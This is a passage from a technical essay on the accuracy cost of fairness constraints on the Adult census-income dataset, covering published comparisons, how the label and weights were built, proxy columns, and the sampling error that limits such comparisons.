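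The gap by race starts out about half as large, and reducing it seems to lower accuracy less. Adversarial debiasing closed nearly four-fifths of it and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. With three splits and no error estimate, that drop is hard to distinguish from zero.

### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

For equalized odds, a single gap can't describe the result fully, but all three papers report something close to the equal opportunity gap.

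| Study | Protected attribute | Model and method | Accuracy before and after | Accuracy cost | Equal opportunity gap before and after | Splits | Error estimate for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boubekraoui and colleagues | Sex | Logistic regression, exponentiated gradient | 83.6% → 82.2% | 1.4 | 14.0 → 4.2 (larger of two differences) | 10 | ±0.4, ±0.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Sex | Average of four models, equalized odds postprocessing | 84.9% → 82.6% | 2.3 | 9.6 → 3.7 | 3 | None |
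| Li and colleagues | Sex | Average of four models, correlation tuning | 84.9% → 84.5% | 0.4 | 9.6 → 2.8 | 3 | None |
| Li and colleagues | Race | Average of four models, equalized odds postprocessing | 84.9% → 84.1% | 0.8 | 7.7 → 4.6 | 3 | None |
| Li and colleagues | Race | Average of four models, MAAT | 84.9% → 84.7% | 0.2 | 7.7 → 2.1 | 3 | None |
| d'Alosio and Moussa | Sex | Random forest, FairRF | 84.1% → 85.6% | −1.5 | 8.0 → 9.4 | 20 | ±0.2, ±0.4 |
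| d'Alosio and Moussa | Race | Random forest, FairRF | 84.1% → 85.5% | −1.4 | 4.9 → 3.2 | 20 | ±0.2, ±0.3 |

Only exponentiated gradient and the postprocessing method of Hardt and colleagues targeted equalized odds in this comparison. With sex as the protected attribute, they lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 2.3 points, respectively. Correlation tuning, which adjusts the training data to weaken the statistical link between sex and the outcome, left a smaller equal opportunity gap than postprocessing and reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points.

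Correlation tuning solved an easier problem than postprocessing did, so this comparison overstates its advantage. It came close to equal opportunity but not to equalized odds. Li and colleagues also report the average of the true positive gap and the false positive gap, from which the false positive gap can be calculated. The false positive gap started at about 7.6 points. Postprocessing reduced it to about 1.5 points, and correlation tuning only to about 4.6.

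MAAT's advantage over postprocessing was clearer for race. It had higher accuracy and a smaller true positive gap, and its false positive gap was only about half a point larger.

Enforcing equalized odds also removed about half of the demographic parity gap. In Boubekraoui and colleagues' results, the gap fell from 18.5 to 9.5 points, close to the 10.7 points calculated earlier for a classifier that satisfied equalized odds.

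Boubekraoui and colleagues also imposed both constraints at once. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, less than under either constraint alone, because the combined version closed much less of each gap. Neither constraint came close to holding, since the demographic parity gap was still 7.7 points and the difference in the table was still 11.9.

The equal opportunity gap before any constraint depends heavily on the model. D'Alosio and Moussa found a gap between the sexes of 8.0 points with a random forest, 12.2 with logistic regression and 14.9 with a support vector machine. The demographic parity gap was between 18.5 and 19.1 points for all three. An equal opportunity constraint therefore has to close a gap nearly twice as large with the support vector machine as with the random forest.

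### Older results

In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues tested exponentiated gradient on Adult, using one random split with a quarter of the rows for testing. They tried logistic regression and boosted decision trees, grouping people either by sex or by both sex and race, which gives four groups. They published the results only as graphs, without exact numbers. Across their four datasets, they found that almost every method could remove much of the gap between groups with little effect on accuracy. The only exception they named was a Dutch census dataset. Reweighting the training data often left a substantial gap. Postprocessing removed it, but sometimes made more errors than exponentiated gradient at a similar gap.

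In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied 17 bias mitigation methods to eight tasks, including Adult by sex and Adult by race. They used seven models and repeated every combination on 50 random splits. The methods significantly reduced performance in 53% of cases, averaged over 11 performance measures. They significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases and worsened both performance and fairness in 25%.

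Here too, the results depend on the measure. Performance fell in 42% to 66% of cases across the 11 performance measures, and fairness improved in 24% to 59% of cases across the four fairness measures.

These percentages cover all eight tasks, so they are not estimates for Adult, and they count cases rather than measure how much accuracy was lost. Chen and colleagues class a drop as large if it is at least 0.8 times the standard deviation over repeated runs. In d'Alosio and Moussa's runs on Adult, the standard deviation was only 0.2 to 0.4 points, so a drop of 0.3 points could count as large. The 2018 and 2022 findings are therefore compatible, because a method can reduce accuracy reliably but only slightly.

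Chen and colleagues also judged each method against a benchmark that works like the coin-flipping lender. They replaced a random 10%, 20% or more of the predictions with the more common label and recorded how accuracy and the gap changed. A method that can't beat this benchmark isn't worth using. The reject option only just passes the same test on the 2026 figures for Adult.

### Does accuracy have to fall?

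With FairRF, accuracy rose by about 1.5 points and the demographic parity gap shrank by about three points. d'Alosio and Moussa used an evolutionary search to vary the random forest's settings and the share of people in the training data whose recorded sex or race it flipped. The search kept the candidates with the best combinations of accuracy and gap.

Fairness itself probably did not produce the extra accuracy, because flipping people's recorded sex adds no information about their income. Better settings for the forest are a more plausible source, although the ordinary forest had also been tuned. A similar search for accuracy alone would settle this, but the paper does not include one. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the search scored its candidates on a separate validation set or on the test set. Using the test set would inflate the final accuracy. The negative cost in the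 table therefore compares two forests with different tuning. It shows that a researcher can sometimes improve on a given baseline in both accuracy and fairness, but it does not measure how much accuracy the best available forest would lose under a constraint.

A weak baseline can make this effect much larger. Li and colleagues also gave the Adult task to language models, with each person's record written out as text. With no examples, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, was right for 76.8% of people and had a demographic parity gap of 26.2 points between the sexes. With 16 examples that a search had selected for accuracy and fairness, it reached 82.9% with a gap of 13.2 points. This 6.1-point gain in accuracy started from a baseline barely above the constant predictor, and the final accuracy was still below the 84.9% that the four conventional models averaged with no fairness method.

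Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, offer a more general argument against a fixed trade-off. Their result is about scores that are calibrated overall, meaning that among all the people with a score of 0.3, for instance, 30% are truly positive. Such a score can still treat groups differently in two ways:

- Miscalibration within groups: people with the same score have different chances of being truly positive, depending on their group.
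- Imbalance across groups: people with the same true label have different average scores, depending on their group.

Elzayn and Goldin prove that, for any such score and a yes-or-no outcome:

Miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (group's share of the truly positive − group's share of the truly negative)

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the true label (1 or 0). Each difference on the left gets more weight where there are more people and where the two groups are more evenly mixed. On Adult, women are about 15% of high earners and 39% of everyone else, so the bracket is about −0.24 for every model, and only the error can change. The lower the error, the smaller the total to be divided between miscalibration and imbalance.

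The identity also covers yes-or-no classifiers if everyone with the same prediction gets the same score, equal to the share of them who are truly positive. In the invented example with 40 people, 11 of the 17 people with a positive prediction were truly positive, so their score is 0.65. The score is 0.17 for the 23 people with a negative prediction. Here are the figures before and after the researcher lowered group B's threshold to close the demographic parity gap. Differences are group A minus group B.

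| | Original classifier | Demographic parity gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 67.5% |
| Mean squared error | 0.1797 | 0.1989 |
| Miscalibration | 0.0329 | 0.0625 |
| Imbalance | 0.0150 | −0.0095 |
| Total | 0.0479 | 0.0530 |

The total rose because the classifier became less accurate. Imbalance shrank and changed direction, and miscalibration nearly doubled. After the change, 8 of the 11 people predicted positive in group A were actually positive, compared with 4 of the 11 in group B.

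Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are better seen as complements than as competing goals. This is correct for the total they define, but closing a particular gap may still reduce accuracy. Two features of the identity also limit what we can infer from it about accuracy losses on Adult.

One is that differences in opposite directions cancel out, as the negative figure in the example shows, so a small total can hide large differences. The other is that demographic parity doesn't appear in the total. A step in the proof shows how the two are related:

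Miscalibration = (A's population share × B's population share) × (difference in base rates − difference in average scores)

If both groups have the same average score, miscalibration equals the difference in base rates multiplied by the two population shares, however accurate the score is. In the example, that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.0625. The constant predictor is the extreme case, with none of the gaps defined earlier but the largest total of any calibrated score, all of it miscalibration. People who care about demographic parity and people who care about calibration would rank it in opposite ways.

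Elzayn and Goldin checked the identity on Adult by training four kinds of model on a growing number of columns, always excluding sex. As the error fell, the total also fell, staying close to the predicted line. Since the identity is a theorem, this mainly confirms that the estimates are reliable on a dataset of this size.

Their second experiment is more useful for judging the loss of accuracy. They applied standard fairness methods, including exponentiated gradient, reweighting, postprocessing and the reject option, to Adult and three other datasets. Methods that reduced either miscalibration or imbalance tended to increase the other and to lower accuracy, which increased the total. The Adult results are in graphs without printed values, but they agree with the tables above, in which the methods that came closest to demographic parity between the sexes widened the equal opportunity gap and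 usually lost some accuracy.

Maity and colleagues argued in 2020, in *There is no trade-off*, that enforcing fairness can also improve accuracy when the classifier is used on a population that differs from the one in the training data. None of the results above could reveal this effect. In the invented population of 200 men and 100 women, for example, demographic parity changed the label to positive for ten women who each had a 40% chance of being truly positive, which lost two correct labels on average. If women's pay has risen since the training data was collected, and the true chance is now 60%, the same ten changes would gain two correct labels on average. They would lose more than two if women's pay had fallen instead.

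Whether a constraint helps in this way depends on how the population has changed, so a researcher has to test both the constrained and unconstrained classifiers on the new population. Comparing the constrained classifier's accuracy on the new population with the unconstrained classifier's accuracy on the old data would mix the effect of the constraint with the effect of the population change. The 2026 measurements all use training and test rows from the same 1994 survey, so they estimate how much accuracy the constraint loses when the population has not changed.

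### Why the published costs can't be pooled

It would be convenient to average these costs into one figure for Adult, but the papers don't measure the same thing.

The first obstacle to comparing results is that papers define the gap differently. Agarwal and colleagues (2018) measure how far a group's rate is from the overall rate, while the 2026 papers measure the difference between two groups. A demographic parity gap of 18.5 points between men and women is only about 12.4 points by the 2018 definition. For equalized odds, the conversion is different for true and false positive rates. Women are about 15% of high earners, so their true positive rate differs from the overall rate by 85% of the gap between the sexes. They are 39% of everyone else, so their false positive rate differs from the overall rate by only 61% of the gap. A permitted violation of 5 points under the 2018 definition therefore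 allows a larger gap between the sexes in false positive rates than in true positive rates.

Papers also differ in how they combine the two gaps, even when they use the same name, average odds difference, for the result. Li and colleagues average the absolute differences, while d'Alosio and Moussa average the signed differences. If women's true positive rate is 10 points above men's and their false positive rate is 10 points below, the first method gives 10 points and the second gives zero.

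The methods in the first table also differ in how much of the demographic parity gap between the sexes they closed, and the remaining gaps range from 1.8 to 16.4 points. Scaling the accuracy losses up to full closure would not make them comparable, since closing the last part of the gap usually reduces accuracy more than closing the first.

The papers also differ in which rows they use. Agarwal and colleagues used all 48,842 rows, d'Alosio and Moussa used the 45,222 without missing entries, and Boubekraoui and colleagues used 30,940. Li and colleagues list 48,842 rows but also removed those with missing entries. Dropping these rows lowers the constant predictor's accuracy from 76.1% to 75.2%. This 0.9-point drop is larger than several of the costs in the tables, so subtracting one paper's constrained accuracy from another paper's baseline can produce an apparent cost or gain that comes only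 from the difference in data.

Li and colleagues found that earlier studies of language models had changed the test data more drastically, by using samples with equal numbers of each group and each label. The average demographic parity gap grew by 138% when Li and colleagues switched from these balanced samples of Adult to random ones. Half of each group is truly positive in the balanced samples, which removes the difference in base rates that causes much of the gap on Adult. The constant predictor's accuracy also drops to 50%, so accuracy figures from the two kinds of sample can't be compared.

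### The range for each constraint

The 2026 studies support rough ranges for conventional models trained and tested on Adult with the usual $50,000 threshold. These ranges exclude FairRF, which closed too little of the gap to count as meeting a constraint, and the reject option, whose 7.3-point loss seems to come mostly from the method.

Closing three-quarters or more of the demographic parity gap between the sexes lowers accuracy by about 1 to 2 points. The best single measurement is a drop of 1.9 points for closing nine-tenths of the gap. Closing less than half of it lowers accuracy by up to about half a point. For race, the only comparable result is a drop of 0.1 points for closing nearly four-fifths of the gap.

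Enforcing equalized odds lowered accuracy by about 1.4 to 2.3 points when applied to sex and 0.2 to 0.8 points when applied to race, with gaps in true positive rates of roughly 2 to 5 points remaining. None of the three studies imposed equal opportunity alone. In principle, it can't lower accuracy more than equalized odds, which includes it, and the result for correlation tuning suggests the loss may be as little as 0.4 points for sex. Several of these figures are small enough that they could be due to chance.

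## How does the way Adult was built shape its fairness results?

Every loss of accuracy measured on Adult depends on the $50,000 income threshold that the dataset's creators chose in the 1990s. The public file records only whether each person's income was above $50,000, so researchers can't use it to test other thresholds. In 2021, Ding and colleagues made such tests possible by tracing the data back to the original survey and recovering the incomes.

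### Rebuilding the data with exact incomes

Adult's documentation gives its source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean any of several Census Bureau products. Ding and colleagues turned to the Current Population Survey because of a closely related dataset that Kohavi also helped create. They obtained the survey's 1994 income supplement from IPUMS, a service that distributes census and survey data. The supplement had more than 400 variables that might correspond to Adult's 15 columns (the 14 facts and the label).

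They matched one column at a time. For each column, they picked candidate variables by keyword and translated the survey's codes into Adult's. They accepted a candidate only if every Adult row had a survey record that matched it exactly on the new variable and on all those already matched.

Ding and colleagues exactly matched 13 of Adult's 15 columns when they rebuilt the dataset. Native country matched very closely, but the survey weight, fnlwgt, had no exact match. The rebuilt dataset has 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult, probably because Becker had also filtered on fnlwgt, a step that Ding and colleagues could not repeat.

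### Moving the $50,000 line

Ding and colleagues put the median income in 1994 at $26,000, and an income of $50,000 at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. They present these as percentiles of the US population, but the figures seem to describe the people in Adult, all of whom worked. *FairTest* (2015), which introduced a tool for finding group differences in data, reports that 88% of Black people and 89% of women in Adult have the lower income label. In the related dataset, which includes children and people without jobs and uses another measure of income, only about 6% of people are above $50,000, based on the class ratio that Le Quy and colleagues report.

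In their main experiment, Ding and colleagues varied the income threshold from $6,000 to $70,000 and relabelled everyone each time. At every threshold, they trained an unconstrained gradient boosted decision tree, a model that adds small decision trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. They then applied three methods for achieving demographic parity between men and women: the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues, exponentiated gradient, and postprocessing. They also ran a version of the experiment for equal opportunity.

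The accuracy of the unconstrained model and the size of both gaps varied substantially with the income threshold. Achieving either demographic parity or equal opportunity lowered accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. The results are in graphs without printed values, so there is no exact figure for the drop in accuracy at $25,000 to compare with the 1 to 2 points measured at $50,000.

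Two limits explained earlier help account for this pattern. The difference in base rates determines how much accuracy a perfect predictor loses. That difference must shrink towards zero at very low thresholds, where nearly everyone is positive, and at very high ones, where nearly everyone is negative, so it is largest somewhere in between. The ceiling that the constant predictor sets on the loss also changes with the threshold. It is about nine points for logistic regression at $50,000, but near the median income the constant predictor is right for only about half of people, so a classifier with 75% accuracy could lose up to about 25 points.

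The conflict between fairness measures also depended on the income threshold. When exponentiated gradient enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity gap grew steadily as the threshold rose. The 2026 studies found that closing the demographic parity gap on Adult widened the equal opportunity gap, but they tested only the $50,000 threshold, and the effect may be much weaker at a lower one.

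At high thresholds, so few people earned enough to count as positive that the confidence intervals for the equal opportunity gap became too wide for a meaningful comparison of methods. Adult is already fairly close to this problem at $50,000, because its standard test set of 16,281 people includes only about 590 women who earn more than that.

Ding and colleagues chose the settings for the prototype method at the $50,000 threshold and kept them at every other threshold, so some of that method's extra loss at those thresholds may come from poor tuning. Postprocessing has no comparable settings, so poor tuning can't explain its results.

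Some later work has changed the income threshold. *FETA* (2022), which tests a way of training neural networks to treat similar people alike, uses the rebuilt data with a threshold of $30,000, on the grounds that unfairness is most severe around that level. Most papers still use the original file, so their results apply to a threshold at which enforcing parity reduces accuracy less than usual.

### Why classifiers are more accurate for women and Black people

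On Adult, classifiers are more accurate for historically disadvantaged groups, though the reverse is often true elsewhere. Ding and colleagues found that logistic regression was right for 85% of people overall, but for 92.7% of women and 91.4% of Black people.

Nearly all the women and Black people in Adult have incomes below the threshold, so a classifier can be right about most of them by predicting a low income every time. The table compares logistic regression with this constant predictor. The accuracy for men is calculated from the overall accuracy and the accuracy for women.

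| Group | Constant predictor's accuracy | Logistic regression's accuracy | Improvement | Share of the constant predictor's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76.1% | 85% | 8.9 points | 37% |
| Men | 69.6% | about 81.2% | 11.6 points | 38% |
| Women | 89.1% | 92.7% | 3.6 points | 33% |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | 3.4 points | 28% |

Logistic regression is 11.5 points more accurate for women than for men, but it improves on the constant predictor by far fewer points for women. It also removes a slightly smaller share of the constant predictor's errors for women than for men.

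High accuracy for a group can also hide a model's failure to identify that group's high earners. Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on the rebuilt data at the $50,000 threshold, and the model identified 58.0% of the white high earners but only 46.5% of the Black ones. Someone looking only at accuracy could conclude that such a model favours Black people.

A claim of equal accuracy therefore means little on Adult. A method could bring women's accuracy down to men's by mislabelling another 11.5% of women, without helping anyone. It could also narrow the difference by improving its predictions for men without changing those for women. To test whether a method helps a group for which a classifier performs badly, researchers need data in which that group has lower accuracy, or at least need to report the true positive and false positive rates separately.

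### Whose income does the label record?

The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes Adult's task as predicting whether an individual's annual income exceeds $50,000. But according to its notes on a related dataset, *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), Adult's label was based on adjusted gross income, whereas the newer dataset uses total personal income.

Adjusted gross income is a tax filer's taxable income from all sources, minus certain items such as some retirement contributions. Survey interviewers did not ask for it. IPUMS explains that the Census Bureau estimates it with a model that simulates people's tax returns. When a married couple files a joint return, the figure covers both spouses. According to IPUMS's entry for one version of this variable, *UH_AGI_A1*, the value in the 1992 to 2010 surveys comes from the head of the tax filing unit. The U.S. Census Bureau (2022) describes the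 same structure in a later version of the model, from 2004, which groups household members into filing units and then calculates adjusted gross income within each unit.

*Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018), a database paper about misleading comparisons between groups, points out that Adult's label could be household income. It concludes that Adult "should not be used to investigate gender discrimination". Adjusting for marital status, education and other columns changes the base rates from 30% for men and 11% for women to 25% and 23%. Marital status accounts for most of the change, because Adult contains more married men than married women, and married people have the higher-income label much more often.

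The small adjusted difference doesn't show that men and women had nearly equal incomes. If the label combines spouses' incomes, it can't show whether they did. The paper also cautions that the data doesn't meet the assumptions needed for causal conclusions.

The tax figure may also explain why two-thirds of the people in Adult are men. Becker kept only people with an adjusted gross income above $100. If the survey file put a couple's income on one spouse's record, usually the husband's, this filter would have removed many working wives and left their husbands with the combined income. That would raise men's base rate, which would widen the gap between the sexes and increase the accuracy lost by closing it.

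This account is an inference from the documentation, and nobody has established how many rows the problem affects. The rebuilt data would have the same problem, since Ding and colleagues applied the same filters wherever they could.

Fabris and colleagues note that people tend to under-report their income in household surveys, which would cause some people who earned more than $50,000 to be labeled as earning less. Brady and Bass (2021) compared the Current Population Survey with tax records for 2010 and found that the survey measured wages well but missed more than half of retirement income and more than a third of investment income.

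If the 1994 data had the same weakness, the missing income would have belonged disproportionately to older people. Researchers who use age as the protected attribute often compare people aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older. Under-reporting would lower the second group's base rate, which is already lower, and so exaggerate the gap. The effect on the gap between the sexes is harder to predict. Both effects may be modest, because everyone in Adult worked and most of them probably lived mainly on wages.

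### Survey weights and missing rows

The fnlwgt column estimates how many people in the population each record represents. According to the original description, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset*, the Census Bureau adjusted the weights to match population totals by state, Hispanic origin, race, age and sex. The survey sampled each state separately, so the weights are comparable only within a state, but Adult has no state column.

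The repository's notes on the related dataset advise analysts to use the weight when drawing conclusions about the population, but to keep it out of classifiers. Fairness researchers usually follow only the second part. AIF360, the AI Fairness 360 software package, drops fnlwgt by default and weights every row equally. An 18-point gap on Adult therefore applies to the people in the file, and the gap among American workers in 1994 could be larger or smaller. The omission matters much less when comparing two methods on the same rows.

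Leaving fnlwgt in as an input causes a different problem, because the Census Bureau used race and sex to set the weights. *Not All Features Deserve Attention* (2025), a paper on generating artificial tables, reports that fnlwgt, marital status, age and education together determine both race and sex in Adult. This probably overstates how well a classifier could infer race and sex for new people, since fnlwgt takes so many values that the combination nearly identifies a single row. Still, a researcher who removes race and sex but keeps fnlwgt hasn't fully hidden either.

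Dropping the weight can also lead researchers to delete real people as duplicates. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) drops fnlwgt and a redundant education column from Adult's training file, then deletes duplicate rows, which reduces the file from about 32,560 people to 26,904. Without the weight, two people who match on age, job, education and every other remaining column look like one person entered twice. Deleting these rows leaves fewer people with the most common profiles. If those profiles belong mostly to young, single people on low pay, the share of high earners rises, and the gaps change for reasons unrelated to the model.

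Missing entries have a smaller effect. According to University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, a copy of the original notes, they occur only in the columns for type of employer, occupation and native country. The base rates with and without the incomplete rows imply that only about 13% of the people in those rows earn over $50,000. Deleting these rows therefore makes the sample slightly richer but hardly changes the gap in base rates between men and women.

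### Columns that give away the answer or the person's sex

The Census Bureau capped recorded capital gains at $99,999 so that nobody could identify very wealthy respondents. The cap has almost no effect on the usual task, because anyone who reaches it is well above the $50,000 threshold. It could matter if a researcher moved the threshold close to $100,000.

A more serious problem is that the bureau's tax model produced the capital gain and capital loss columns as well as adjusted gross income, which includes capital gains. For people with such gains, the classifier's inputs include part of the sum that decides the label. Someone with a recorded gain of $80,000 is almost certain to have a positive label. This makes Adult easier than a task in which a bank or employer has to predict income from someone's job and education. It also means that a fairness constraint loses more accuracy when it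 changes these people's predictions than it would if their probabilities were closer to one half.

The race column has five values, one of which is the outdated category "Asian-Pac-Islander". Researchers commonly reduce them to two, white and non-white, as AIF360 does by default. In the counts from *FairTest*, 75% of white people, 88% of Black people and 73% of Asian people have the lower label. The gap in base rates between white and Black people is 13 points, while Asian people have a slightly higher base rate than white people. Combining Black and Asian people in one group therefore understates the gap for Black people. A constraint on the combined group will also seem to reduce accuracy less, and it could be met by giving more positive labels to Asian people alone.

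AIF360 also keeps the relationship column by default, so a classifier trained without the sex column can often still infer sex from the values "Husband" and "Wife". Adult therefore probably understates how much accuracy a lender would lose if the law barred it from using sex and its records had no column like relationship.

By contrast, methods that try to remove all traces of sex from the data may lose more accuracy on Adult than they would on data where sex and marriage were easier to separate. They have to blur the difference between "Husband" and other values, and that difference helps predict the label, especially if the label includes a spouse's income.

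Dropping the relationship column as well would not fully solve the problem. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) examined how income classifiers trained on Adult encode marital status. Relationship status was a strong proxy for it, but so was a combination of age, sex and capital losses. A model might similarly infer sex from a combination of occupation, working hours and marital status.

### What does a cost mean when nobody makes a decision?

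Even with perfect columns and labels, it would be unclear what practical loss a drop in accuracy on Adult represents, because the people in the dataset weren't applying for anything and no institution accepted or refused them. Fabris and colleagues call Adult's prediction task contrived and see little social use in predicting income from facts such as education and occupation.

Some researchers do see a use for predicting income. *Few-Shot Fairness* (2024), which tests whether language models can follow fairness instructions, suggests that the predictions could help banks assess creditworthiness, insurers set premiums and governments design welfare programmes. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021), a statistics paper on controlling error rates across groups, connects the task to federal spending on food, health care and housing.

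However, these uses would need different classifiers. A funding programme needs a good estimate of how many people in a population are poor, not a prediction of whether each person earns over $50,000. A bank that wants to know an applicant's income can usually ask for proof.

Which label is favourable also differs between the suggested uses. To satisfy demographic parity, a perfect predictor would mislabel roughly 3,150 women as high earners. Those women might get loans if a bank used the predictions, but they might lose benefits if a welfare office did, and the constraint would then have harmed the group it was meant to help. Accuracy would fall by 6.4 points in both cases.

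One of the main arguments for accepting a loss of accuracy is weaker for Adult because its label is meant to record what people actually earned. The argument is that where labels record a biased decision, as in Kamiran and Calders' hiring example, a constrained classifier that disagrees with them may be correcting an injustice. Discrimination may well have lowered women's pay, but a classifier that labels a woman who earned $20,000 as a high earner is still wrong about her income, and its error doesn't raise her pay. The argument would apply if a company used predicted income to set salaries, because past discrimination in pay would carry over into new offers.

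Ding and colleagues answer this objection by distinguishing research on inequality from research on algorithms, and they use census data only for the second. Testing whether a method satisfies its constraint, or comparing it with another method, requires realistic data with protected attributes and different base rates across groups, but it doesn't require a real decision. Adult's history fits this purpose, since the original notes list the error rates of 16 learning algorithms, from 14% to 21%, and recommend the dataset as a "hard domain with a nice number of records".

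The reply works well for claims about what a method can do. For example, exponentiated gradient closed most of the demographic parity gap on Adult, and that result holds whether or not anyone uses the predictions. Failures are informative too, since the reject option's large loss of accuracy is a good reason to examine the method before using it elsewhere.

Adult works less well for claims about how much fairness constraints reduce accuracy. In a real application, the decision being made determines the income threshold. For instance, a lender might need to know whether applicants earn enough to repay a particular loan. Adult isn't tied to any decision, so there is no reason to prefer the small accuracy loss at $50,000 to the larger one near $25,000. Fabris and colleagues advise scepticism towards broad claims about the real world based on datasets like Adult, and at least one software package,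 mlr3fairness, now includes a warning about the dataset's known problems in *Adult Dataset*.

Rankings of methods fall between these two kinds of claim. They don't require a decision, but a ranking at $50,000 may not hold at another threshold, because the effectiveness of every method Ding and colleagues tested changed with the threshold. Researchers can check this with the rebuilt data. If one method loses less accuracy than another at the same remaining gap for every threshold from $15,000 to $60,000, the arbitrary choice of $50,000 can't be the reason.

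## How large must a difference be to exceed sampling error?

One method can also outrank another on Adult by chance, whatever the income threshold, because a different test set would give slightly different figures. Sampling error is the difference between a figure measured on a sample and its value in the population sampled. Researchers cannot observe it directly, but its typical size depends mainly on the number of people tested, so they can work out which differences a dataset is large enough to detect.

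### The margin around one accuracy figure

Suppose a classifier is right about a share a of the population, and a researcher tests it on n people drawn at random. The measured accuracy varies from one draw to the next. Its standard deviation over many draws is the standard error:

Standard error of an accuracy = √(a(1 − a) / n)

In about 95% of draws, the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. That distance is the 95% margin.

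| Test set | People | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, standard test set | 16,281 | 85% | 0.28 points | ±0.55 points |
| German credit, 30% of the rows | 300 | 75% | 2.5 points | ±4.9 points |

The margin of error on German credit is nine times as wide as on Adult. A measured accuracy of 75% on German credit is consistent with a true accuracy of about 70% to 80%, and a model that always predicts good credit is right for 70% of applicants.

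In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) trained boosted trees on 20 random splits of each dataset, with a third of the rows held out for testing. The standard deviation of accuracy across splits was 0.21 points on Adult and 2.29 on German credit. These results allow a rough check of the formula, which predicts 0.26 and 2.33.

The 1.96 rule is an approximation that works well for large samples. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) uses a wider margin from Hoeffding's inequality, √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n), which holds for any sample size and any accuracy. This margin is ±1.1 points on Adult and ±7.8 on German credit.

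None of these margins accounts for mistakes made in building the dataset. A larger test set would not correct a label that records a couple's income as one person's. For German credit, even the population is hard to define, because bad loans were deliberately oversampled.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same people

An accuracy cost is a difference between two accuracies, each with its own sampling error. If a researcher tested the two classifiers on separate sets of people, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times that of one accuracy, and the margins would be ±0.8 points on Adult and ±6.9 on German credit. Raschka (2018) points out in *Algorithm Comparison* that this calculation assumes two independent test sets, but fairness researchers usually test both classifiers on the same people. If the test set happens to contain many hard cases, both accuracies fall, and much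 of the error cancels out of the difference. Raschka therefore recommends a paired test, which compares the two classifiers person by person.

People whom both classifiers label correctly, or both label wrongly, have no effect on the difference. Only the others matter, and their share of the test set is the disagreement rate q. With just two possible labels, exactly one classifier is right whenever the predictions differ, so q is also the share of people whose predicted label the constraint changes. Writing d for the accuracy cost:

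Standard error of an accuracy cost = √((q − d²) / n), or roughly √(q / n)

| Disagreement rate | 95% margin, Adult (16,281 people) | 95% margin, German credit (300 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | ±0.22 points | ±1.6 points |
| 5% | ±0.34 points | ±2.5 points |
| 10% | ±0.49 points | ±3.6 points |
| 20% | ±0.69 points | ±5.1 points |

Papers on fairness constraints rarely report q, the share of predictions that the constraint changes, but the change in the gap sets a lower limit on it. Boubekraoui and colleagues reduced the demographic parity gap between men and women on Adult by 16.7 points. Women make up a third of the dataset, so raising their rate of positive predictions by 16.7 points changes at least 5.5% of all predictions. Lowering the men's rate by the same amount changes at least 11%. A q of 10% is therefore a reasonable estimate for a strong constraint.

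McNemar's test is the usual paired test for this purpose. Write n₁₀ for the number of people whom only the first classifier labels correctly, and n₀₁ for the number whom only the second does. Stata's *approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025), a guide from the makers of a statistics package, gives the formula:

χ² = (n₀₁ − n₁₀)² / (n₀₁ + n₁₀)

If the two classifiers are equally accurate in the population, χ² exceeds 3.84 in only about 5% of samples. Suppose a constraint changes the predictions for 1,628 people in Adult's test set. The unconstrained classifier got 895 of them right, and the constrained one got the other 733 right. Accuracy falls by 1 percentage point, and χ² is 16.1, far above 3.84. On German credit, suppose the constraint changes 31 predictions, of which the unconstrained classifier got 17 right and the constrained one got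 14 right. Accuracy again falls by 1 percentage point, but χ² is only 0.3. With 30 changed predictions, the split would have to be at least 21 to 9, a drop of 4 percentage points, for χ² to exceed 3.84.

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) compared five tests by how often they detect a difference when none exists. McNemar's test was the only one with an acceptable rate of these false positives for algorithms that a researcher can run only once.

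By this standard, the 1.9-point cost that Boubekraoui and colleagues measured on Adult is clearly more than chance. The 0.1-point cost that Li and colleagues found for race could be chance, at least on a single test set of the standard size. Their method narrowed the racial gap by 7.7 points, and Le Quy and colleagues report that 14% of the people in Adult are non-white, so the method must have changed at least 1.1% of predictions. This makes the margin at least ±0.16 points.

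### How many test cases does a given cost require?

A difference equal to the 95% margin is still easy to miss. If the true cost is exactly that large, the measured cost will fall below the margin in half of all samples. The probability that a test detects a real difference is its power, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. To reach it, the true cost has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to pass the test and another 0.84 to allow for bad luck. This gives:

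Test cases needed ≈ 2.8² × q / d² ≈ 7.85 × q / d²

| True accuracy cost | Test cases needed at q = 5% | Test cases needed at q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 15,700 | 31,400 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,850 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 |
| 3 points | 440 | 870 |

If a fairness constraint changes 10% of predictions, detecting a drop in accuracy of one percentage point takes about 7,850 test cases. Adult's test set has about twice that many, while the entire German credit dataset has about an eighth as many.

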